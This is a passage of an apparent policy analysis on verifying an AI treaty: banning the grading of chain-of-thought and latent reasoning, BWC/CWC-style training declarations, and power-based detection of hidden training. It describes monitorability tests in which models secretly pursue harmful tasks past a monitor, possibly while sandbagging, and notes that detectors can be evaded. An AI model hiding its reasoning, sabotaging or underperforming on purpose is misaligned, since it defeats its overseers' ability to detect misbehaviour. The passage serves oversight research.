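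A much simpler rule, quoted in a blog by Willison (2026), would forbid the company with the top-ranked model to use that model for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access to it. A competitor could then use the model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and shift the ban to the new leader. The proponent's claim that the frontier would stand still by definition therefore doesn't follow. The rule would also require a ranking that includes unreleased models.

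### The sceptics' case

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. A company's research process involves many models, automatic tests and people, and each automated step relies on a signal that stands in for human judgement. The signal is good and reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. Salvaggio argues that success at these tasks does not show that models can choose research questions or recognise that an approach has failed.

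In a 2026 study, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a major conference, but not the papers themselves. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at the research, and kept using approaches that had clearly failed.

Others suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, saw no cause for concern and expected progress to continue, possibly faster.

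In Anthropic's safety experiment, the agents formed and tested their own hypotheses, which is evidence against part of Salvaggio's argument. But people had supplied the scoring rules, which supports another part of it. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that models now do well. If that is right, research could accelerate a great deal even if people keep choosing the questions.

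The objection to the word "self" is a strong one for treaty drafters, whatever one thinks about the speed of AI progress. If a company uses a competitor's model to design its own next model, no system has improved itself, but the research is just as automated. Companies could therefore evade a ban on "self-improvement" by swapping models. A treaty should instead name the acts it forbids, such as starting a large training run without human decisions.

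### Restricting research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty avoids the question of whether people or machines do the research. Article VIII restricts certain research whoever carries it out. The version published by If Anyone Builds It has five categories:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they improve capability or efficiency;
- training spread over many locations, or designed for consumer hardware;
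- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty's inspectorate would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. States would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent banned research and could not help others do it by funding, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips.

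The version by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It drops the separate category for other approaches to AI, though it can still cover them, and exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. It restricts better training methods only if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing required. This wording allows a lot of harmless work, but it also requires officials to predict a project's results. The transformer, for example, came out of research on machine translation, which in 2017 would have looked like a specific application.

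The draft can change much faster than the chemical schedules. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the inspectorate could immediately change which research is restricted. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and any council member could veto it.

Scher and colleagues propose a whitelist of training techniques for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Inspectors sent by the United States and China would check the code against the whitelist on site and give written approval before the run started. The treaty's inspectorate would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run.

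A blacklist, like the annex of banned methods, allows everything it does not mention. This does little harm to legitimate research, but a new method stays legal until someone notices it and persuades the parties to list it. A whitelist allows only the methods it lists, so it bans new ones from the day someone invents them. It also makes inspection easier, because an unfamiliar technique is reason enough to stop a run, even if nobody yet knows what it does.

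With a list of approved techniques, officials must decide how broadly to define each one. If the list included "reinforcement learning" without further detail, it would permit grading a model's reasoning. If it specified every setting, engineers would need permission to fix a bug. Companies would also have to reveal their secret methods to get them approved, and outsiders could learn from the list which methods work. Even a technique that made models easier to oversee would have to wait for approval.

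American nuclear law provides a precedent for restriction by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private, unless the government releases it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. AI would be harder to restrict, because universities around the world teach its methods and millions of people can write the code.

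Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing would stop working without such restrictions because algorithms keep improving. They also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less computing. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

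This reply is convincing if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades. It does not justify a general whitelist in a treaty meant only to keep models' reasoning readable, since most new training techniques don't affect that. A blacklist and a duty to declare new techniques used in large runs would suit such a treaty better.

The draft also leaves a gap for research done by AI. It lets people keep using existing models because, in 2025, it was not clear that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic's figures from 2026 make that assumption doubtful. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

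### Ranking the candidates by precision

The order below, from most to least precise, is based on how exactly a treaty could define a violation, not on how easily inspectors could find one.

| Candidate for a ban | What an inspector would have to show | Main room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Grading reasoning directly | The reward changes when only the reasoning changes | Which text counts as reasoning |
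| Latent reasoning above a depth ceiling | The model exceeds a set number of hidden steps | Which intermediate states people can read |
| Techniques missing from a whitelist | The code uses something not on the list | When a variation becomes a new technique |
| Large runs without human decisions | Nobody made the required choices | Whether an approval was genuine |
| Restricted research | The work would significantly raise capabilities | What the research will lead to |
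| Indirect pressure on reasoning | Training made the reasoning less informative | How to measure the loss, and what caused it |
| Recursive self-improvement, as the 2026 statements use the term | A system is improving itself | What the term means |

AI-run research comes last in this order, though it may be the most important item in the table. Drafters who want to limit it soon would have to work piecemeal, by requiring human decisions before large runs and restricting the techniques those runs may use. Small-scale automated research would remain legal under both rules.

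## Asking states to declare their training

Inspectors cannot check a training run they don't know about, so a treaty would need states to declare the runs it covers. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) handle declarations very differently. BWC parties exchange yearly reports that nobody has to verify. CWC parties are legally required to submit declarations, which the treaty's implementing body, the OPCW, compares with other states' figures and with what inspectors find on site.

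### Yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The text of the BWC requires no regular reports. At a conference in 1986, its parties agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs) to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's biological work. Experts from 39 states drew up the first forms in 1987, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). In 1991 the parties added questions about biodefence, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The forms have changed little since, apart from the removal in 2011 of one on contacts between scientists. The six that remain are due every year by 15 April.

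| Form | What a state reports |
|---|---|
| A | Laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, and national biodefence programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, since 1946 |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people |

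A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form.

Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties reported in any year. The record, set in 2024, is 113 reports. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had sent the BWC Implementation Support Unit their reports for that year. The unit's chief said in a briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), that 35 states had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020. The unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022, mostly with donated money, and its chief warned that the gains could reverse if the donations stopped.

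States have several reasons for not filing. The 1986 conference called the measures "politically binding", and governments still disagree about whether that means they must report or merely should. Preparing a report can also take a lot of work. A third of the officials who answered a poll at a 2024 workshop spent more than two weeks on their country's report, and in many countries the responsible official has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries.

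Most governments let only other BWC parties read their reports, and 65 per cent of reports were restricted in this way in 2025. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) counted 31 public reports out of 104 for 2023. They heard that some governments may not know their reports are restricted, because they chose the setting years ago and never looked at it again.

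The support unit can count the reports but has no mandate to analyse them. One reason is the cost of translation. Governments may write in any of six languages, and one estimate put human translation of everything at about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's budget, though machine translation has reduced this problem. Analysis is also politically difficult because it can easily turn into a judgement about who is complying, which the parties have never authorised anyone to make. In August 2025, when the parties discussed letting the unit compile "factual information" from the reports, Iran wanted to rule out the use of open sources.

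Governments could analyse the reports themselves, but few do. Of the roughly 60 officials in the workshop poll, 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever did. These officials were responsible for preparing their own countries' reports, so readership across governments as a whole is unlikely to be much higher.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have the unit compile factual information and the parties review the forms every five years. Delegates provisionally agreed on a later version of the section on CBMs on 21 August 2026, according to CBW Events' daily summary of the negotiations, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement counts only if they adopt the whole report at their last session, due to start on 7 December. Compiling the reports would make them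 easier to use, but it would not establish whether they are true.

### False and incomplete reports

The Soviet Union joined the first exchange in 1987 while running its secret weapons programme. In 1992 Russia admitted, in the new form for declaring past programmes, that offensive work had taken place. The US government has complained ever since that Russia's reports do not properly document what became of the weapons.

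The United States also left out of its reports the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomblet and a small germ plant that the Pentagon built from commercial equipment to see how easily others could build one. Journalists revealed both projects in September 2001. Officials considered both defensive, so a state that believes it is complying may still leave out its most sensitive work. AI companies would be tempted to leave out their best training methods.

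Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people, most of them from BWC delegations, about what the reports achieve. Many worried about inaccurate or missing information, and several thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating. Some mistakes are innocent, for example when governments define biodefence differently. No one is responsible for asking a government to explain an odd entry, and only a few delegations said they did so privately. Some interviewees feared that a formal process for such questions would seem confrontational and discourage states from reporting at all.

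The forms are also out of date. They focus on laboratories with the strictest containment, although scientists can do much of the important work on dangerous organisms in less secure ones. Floor space and staff numbers are less informative than in the 1980s, because researchers can now do on a small scale what once needed a large plant. A form for AI training would go out of date much sooner.

The reports have some benefits, often for the state that writes them. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them learn what their own laboratories were doing and find gaps in their laws. Poorer countries use the reports to look for partners. But Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports have not meaningfully affected confidence in compliance. An interview study can only collect opinions about such an effect, but the conclusion is plausible because so few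 people read the reports.

### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A state that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the industrial sites that the treaty covers. After that, it declares each spring what its industry did in the previous calendar year, and each autumn what its plants expect to do with scheduled chemicals in the following year. Companies send their figures to an office in their own government, called the national authority, which forwards them to the OPCW.

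Sites must declare more detail about more dangerous chemicals. For a Schedule 2 chemical, such as thiodiglycol, a site declares the quantities it made, processed or consumed. For a Schedule 3 chemical, it can give a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A site that makes only unlisted organic chemicals usually doesn't have to name them. It declares only its main activities, its approximate number of plants and a broad range for total output. The OPCW therefore learns where ordinary factories are but little about their business.

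Inspectors check the declarations against a site's equipment and records. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, they carried out 241 industry inspections a year, about one for every twenty sites open to inspection.

The OPCW can also check some declarations without sending inspectors, because both the exporting and the importing country declare trade in scheduled chemicals. Suppose one state declares that it exported 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which declares imports of 5 tonnes. The OPCW then asks both to explain the difference. Such mismatches are common and usually innocent. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or the two customs services may classify a mixture differently. The comparison takes little work and treats both sides alike, but it can't check chemicals that never cross a border, and two conspiring governments could agree on a false figure.

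Even binding declarations can be late or incomplete. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but did not declare its chemical industry until 2000, because it first had to pass a law and write regulations for companies. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and OPCW inspectors checked them over the following years. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, a new government declared several hundred more munitions, filled with mustard agent, that had been hidden.

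### What AI developers must already document

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to write down much of what a treaty on training methods would cover. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, with contents set out in an annex to the Act:

- the architecture and the number of weights;
- the training methods and techniques, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
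- what the model is designed to optimise for;
- where the data came from and how the company selected them;
- the computing power, training time and energy used.

The Act requires more from developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to have. They must also describe how they tested the model and, where relevant, how they fine-tuned it. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends.

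A company that used latent reasoning would have to mention it in the documentation, since it is part of the architecture. But the documentation might not reveal that a company had graded its model's chain of thought, because a phrase like "reinforcement learning with automated graders" describes a training technique but not what the graders read.

The Commission's AI Office and national regulators can demand the documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Foreign governments have no right to any of the documentation. The Act therefore makes it hard for companies to argue that documenting their methods is unworkable, but it does not show that the United States would let Chinese officials read such documentation.

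The Act also has gaps that matter for a method ban. It exempts models a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a developer could experiment with a banned architecture for a long time before documenting it. Developers of open-source models do not have to keep the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

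Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal would cover some of those unreleased models. Companies would publish the rough spread of opaque serial depth (how many steps a model can take without showing them) across all their models near the frontier, including the highest figure for any model in significant use. They would also disclose whether their models send each other internal numbers or store shared memories as such numbers.

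A company unwilling to discuss its architecture could instead report how well its models score on tests when they must answer without a chain of thought, and how well they score overall. If a new design greatly improved the first score but hardly changed the second, it would probably allow more hidden reasoning. An outsider could learn this without knowing how the design works.

Outside experts would see the companies' unredacted evidence on how well people can monitor the models, perhaps every six months. They would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. In one type of experiment, the testers instruct a model to secretly pursue a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. They might also train it to get better at this, in case it is deliberately underperforming. The more often it succeeds without the monitor noticing, the less useful its written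 reasoning is as a safeguard.

Finally, Redwood wants each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would make them acceptable, and how it would weigh performance against monitoring. The company would also disclose roughly what share of its research computing and how many researchers it devotes to these architectures. Treaty members could use these figures as an early warning, since a company usually invests in a method before using it in a large training run.

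Redwood suggests that outsiders could verify the reports on architecture through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel. These methods would work best where employees can contradict their employer without risking prison. They would provide much weaker evidence about a secret government laboratory.

Companies' current disclosures are patchy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators. Two cover whether the reasoning text is natural and whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two cover how well monitoring detects misbehaviour and how much reading the reasoning adds to that monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four,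 although each has been reported by at least one frontier developer.

That makes it hard to argue that any of the indicators is too secret or too expensive to report. They would usefully supplement a treaty declaration but could not replace it, because they describe what a model is like after training, not how it was trained. A low faithfulness score might result from a banned grader or from lawful reinforcement learning.

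### A one-page declaration for a training run

A treaty form could follow the CWC's procedure. The developer would send the form to its national authority before a large training run, and the authority would forward it to the treaty's inspectorate. When the run ended, the developer would file the form again with the actual figures. Engineers often change the data or settings during a run, so the developer should be able to amend the form, dating each change.

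The last column of the table refers to an outsider who cannot see the company's code or training record.

| Field | Reveals trade secrets? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer, data centres and responsible manager | No | Yes |
| 2. Dates, and the type and number of chips | Somewhat | Mostly, from chip sales and electricity use |
| 3. Total operations, including those for earlier models it builds on | Somewhat | Roughly, from field 2 |
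| 4. Other models used as a starting point or a teacher | Somewhat | Rarely |
| 5. Opaque serial depth, as a multiple of a public model's | Slightly | Only if the company releases the model |
| 6. Whether models send each other internal numbers | Slightly | No |
| 7. Share of operations spent on pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| 8. Main sources of data | Yes | Rarely |
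| 9. What the grader receives: the answer, the length of the reasoning, or its text | Slightly | No |
| 10. Techniques that were not in the developer's last declaration | Yes | No |
| 11. Who chose the objective and approved the method | No | Only through interviews |
| 12. Digital fingerprint of the training record | No | Not by itself |

The fields about computing are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they matter least to a method ban. Outsiders can hardly check fields 5, 6 and 9, which would reveal latent reasoning or the grading of written reasoning. Those three fields give away little of commercial value, since they require only a number and a few ticked boxes. Most of the sensitive information is in fields 7, 8 and 10. A treaty that banned only latent reasoning and the grading of reasoning could drop field 10 and accept ranges or broad categories in the other two. A treaty with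 a whitelist of approved techniques could not make these concessions, which is another reason companies would resist a whitelist.

Some false entries would conflict with others in the same declaration. Suppose a developer declares 8,000 H100 chips running for 60 days and a total of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The declared total would mean they ran at only 12 per cent, and the inspectorate should ask what else they were doing. There may well be an innocent explanation, such as hardware failures or a second project on the same chips.

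The inspectorate could also copy the OPCW's comparison of trade figures. Chip makers would declare their sales, cloud companies would declare how much computing they rented to each developer, and developers would declare what they bought and rented. Training methods are harder to check this way because usually nobody outside the company handles the reward. Contractors are a partial exception, since developers hire firms to write training tasks, build graders and recruit people to judge a model's output. If such a firm declared that its staff had scored chains of thought for a developer whose field 9 said "answer only", the inspectorate would have a contradiction to investigate.

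The fingerprint in field 12 is a short string of characters that software calculates from the developer's training record. Any change to the record changes the string. The developer would hand over only the fingerprint and keep the record private. If inspectors later obtained the record, they could tell whether anyone had altered it since the declaration, but not whether it was originally accurate.

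The drafters would also have to set the minimum size of run that developers must declare. A threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could produce a huge number of forms, since sixteen H100s can perform that many in about 18 days, and the BWC's experience suggests that nobody would read most of them. A tiered system like the CWC's would be more manageable. Developers could complete the whole form for runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and file one yearly list for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, giving only the site, the operations, the depth and what the grader received.

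### Whether unverified declarations build trust or give cover

States might agree to exchange such forms long before they agree to inspections, as they did under the BWC. CBW Events reports that some BWC parties regard this voluntary transparency as a distraction from real verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas for verification. In August 2025 the Swiss delegate argued that better reports and progress towards verification reinforce each other, and suggested that some of the forms could become binding declarations. Panama's delegate thought that the reports could also help direct inspections.

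There is little evidence that unverified reports under the BWC have given cheats cover by deceiving other governments. Few officials read the reports, and governments that suspected the Soviet Union relied on intelligence and defectors. A more plausible worry is that governments use the reports to appear cooperative while avoiding anything stricter. Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001 and the treaty still has no inspections, but the reports may have had nothing to do with that. Governments that dislike inspections would probably have opposed them anyway.

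The claim that such reports build trust is also weak. Russia filed a report every year from 2017 to 2021, yet in 2021 the US government formally accused it of having an offensive biological weapons programme. States can also use reporting to continue a quarrel. Russia wants to add a form on military biological work that states carry out abroad, and several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues considered the proposal politically motivated. An AI treaty could have the same problem if states proposed questions mainly to embarrass each other.

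Still, an unverified form could do more for AI than the BWC's forms have done for biology, partly because developers do not always know what their own training code does. Anthropic's graders had access to chains of thought for a long time before anyone noticed. If a manager had needed to sign field 9 before each run, someone might have checked. Similarly, BWC delegations say they learn about their own laboratories by filling in the forms.

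A signed form would also give whistleblowers a specific claim to contradict. An engineer who suspects a violation would only have to show that the company ticked "answer only" when the grader also received the reasoning, rather than explain a complicated training process and argue that it breaks the treaty. The treaty should make a knowingly false entry a violation in itself, since that may be easier to prove than a breach of the ban.

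Declarations help little if nobody reads them, so an AI treaty should give its inspectorate an explicit mandate to analyse them, compare them with other sources and ask states routine questions without accusing them of anything. Twenty analysts at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about the price of 130 H100 chips.

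## Detecting undeclared training from outside the computer

A developer that plans to break a method ban may leave the training run out of its declarations. Other states can't read the code of a run they don't know about. But AI chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. Investigators can use this evidence to find many of the chips and often to tell whether they are training a model, but nobody has yet shown that it can reveal the training method.

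### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track before they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If they did, they would have to find the unregistered chips only once, when the treaty takes effect.

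That search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further research. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was never meant to include smaller sites.

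Epoch AI combines land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment to find and measure data centres, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate a site's power use, but TechSpot reports that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks et al., 2025) suggests that investigators can also ask the companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts.

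All these clues weaken as sites get smaller. The last column of the table assumes each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers, unusual for a building this small | 3 days |
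| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 to 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reveal most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely mainly on a single test, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

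Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. A large site that generates its own power might not appear in the grid's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of existing naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart would add evidence from spies, leaks and whistleblowers, though small sites employ fewer people who might talk.

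The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents. States would have 120 days to register every larger cluster, including the location and serial numbers of its chips, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

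The 16-chip limit is far below what foreign observers can detect. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because so few chips would take years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To enforce the limit, governments would have to search their own territory, using sales records and mandatory reports. This would work against a company that ignores the law, but much less well if the government itself wants to cheat.

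A low limit is still useful for a method ban, because it makes an unregistered cluster a violation whatever its chips are used for. An inspector who finds 500 undeclared chips in a warehouse doesn't have to prove that anyone used them to train a model with latent reasoning.

### Telling training from other work

At a registered site, inspectors need to determine what the chips are computing. Both training and inference include a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. These phases put different demands on a chip, so its power use changes from one to the next.

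In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured these changes from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampling the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers. They then trained a classifier to label a recording as training, inference or non-AI work.

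The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common label. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip draws less current because it is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory rather than calculating. The classifier was still right about 95 per cent of the time when it used roughly one in every 256 measurements, so the equipment could be simpler.

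But all the recordings came from a single chip, and in all the inference recordings the models only processed input text. Models in everyday use also generate text, one token at a time, which loads a chip differently.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested more hardware, with 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded the chips' own readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work. An inspector could collect these readings without seeing any code or data. However, the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a treaty could rely on them only if the chips had tamper-resistant reporting, which does not exist yet.

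*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using a single power meter for a whole data centre, which would avoid the work of putting a probe on every chip. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, so the paper uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes.

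Kimpson and colleagues' method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulated five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with a real site. They also tested only training in which the chips work in step.

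This method raises an alarm when it detects a rhythm like that of training, but such a rhythm can have other causes. A chip's power management can produce a slow rhythm of this kind, and large batches of ordinary inference may too. Fine-tuning at a site that has permission for it would also set off the alarm.

Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, writing text and standing idle), yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 short episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, typically within three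 seconds.

The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about 28 minutes of that time. The detector also depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of that reading as undeclared. Other flaws in the recordings could make the detector miss undeclared work without any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise how the operator makes them.

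Operators can try to disguise their workloads, and detection rates under such attempts have ranged from below half to nearly perfect.

### Whether a signal could identify the method

These tools would be most useful for a treaty that banned all training at certain sites. A method ban permits most training, so if a monitor detects training on a company's chips at a site where the company has declared a training run, inspectors still don't know whether the company is using a banned method.

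None of these studies tried to distinguish a banned training method from a lawful one. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training but gave them all the same label. They did not record reinforcement learning or the training of models that loop or feed internal numbers back into themselves. Rahman and Tajdari's summary of their training runs mentions pre-training and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

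An architecture might be recognisable from outside the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure, and in some cases its weights, from physical signals such as the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Those researchers were studying how to steal models, and nobody was trying to stop them. It is an open question whether the same techniques would work on a frontier model spread over thousands of chips.

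Looping might be detectable because a looped model has fewer weights for the same amount of calculation, so each weight update should take less time relative to the forward and backward passes. But processing more data before each update has the same effect, and developers often change that setting for ordinary reasons. Coconut-style latent reasoning could be easier to notice, since the chips have to calculate the hidden steps one after another instead of all at once. It might be hard to tell apart from reinforcement learning, though, which also includes long stretches of step-by-step calculation while the model writes its attempts.

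Reinforcement learning may well be detectable because it alternates between writing text and updating the model. Kimpson's detector easily told reading from writing, which suggests that such phases are visible in the current. But detecting reinforcement learning would be of little use to inspectors, because nearly every leading company uses it lawfully. Whether training violates a ban on grading written reasoning depends on which text the grader receives, and a power meter probably could not determine that. If the grader is a small program, it needs almost no computing either way. If it is a model, reading the reasoning takes somewhat longer than reading only the answer, but an inspector would have to know the length of both texts to notice.

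Researchers could test the more promising cases cheaply by training pairs of small models that differ only in whether they loop, recording the current, and checking whether a classifier can tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp have also published their recordings, so anyone can check whether the three kinds of training in them look different. If the method failed on one chip, negotiators would know not to rely on it, but success there would not prove that it works in a data centre.

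Kimpson's approach might also help monitor declared training. Inspectors would record the start of a declared run and watch for changes, without needing to know what every banned method looks like. Kimpson did not test this, and the differences in score could be too small to rely on. The detector scored declared work as high as 0.68 and all undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71. Its scores did not distinguish undeclared training from undeclared non-AI work, and two methods of training the same model would probably resemble each other even more. Engineers also constantly adjust training runs, and many of those changes could set off an alarm.

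### False alarms across a thousand sites

Like other detectors, these would raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, a treaty allows 1,000 sites to run finished models but not to train new ones, and five of them train in secret. A detector flags 97 per cent of the sites that train (its sensitivity) and clears 97 per cent of those that don't (its specificity). It will flag about five violators and about 30 of the 995 honest sites, so only about five of the roughly 35 alarms will be real.

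Now suppose the treaty bans only one training method. Half of the 1,000 sites train models, and five of those use the banned method. The same detector flags nearly every site that trains models.

| | Treaty bans all training at the sites | Treaty bans one method |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | About 5 | About 5 |
| Honest sites flagged | About 30 | About 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 7 | 1 in 100 |

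Inspectors could follow up on 35 alarms by asking each operator for an explanation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry without implying guilt. With 500 alarms, inspectors would do about as well by picking names from the list of companies that had declared training.

Combining measurements over time can reduce false alarms under a ban on all training. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the results for successive periods and raise an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Real sites could produce more, since an honest site with an unusual pattern of activity would look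 suspicious day after day. Under a ban on specific methods, more measurements would not help if lawful and banned training produce the same signal.

Acting on an ambiguous signal can have serious consequences. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Its main public evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory, which it said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The United States never proved that the factory had made chemical weapons, and outside experts questioned both the sample and what it meant. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there was no agreed procedure for inspecting the factory first.

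### How much training could go undeclared

A company could also train in secret at a registered site, alongside its declared work. The site's total electricity use might seem to rule this out, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would miss. Measuring Nvidia A100 chips, they found that a typical declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending on conditions a meter can't detect. The same electricity use is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing. In simplified form, their limit is:

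hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty about other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

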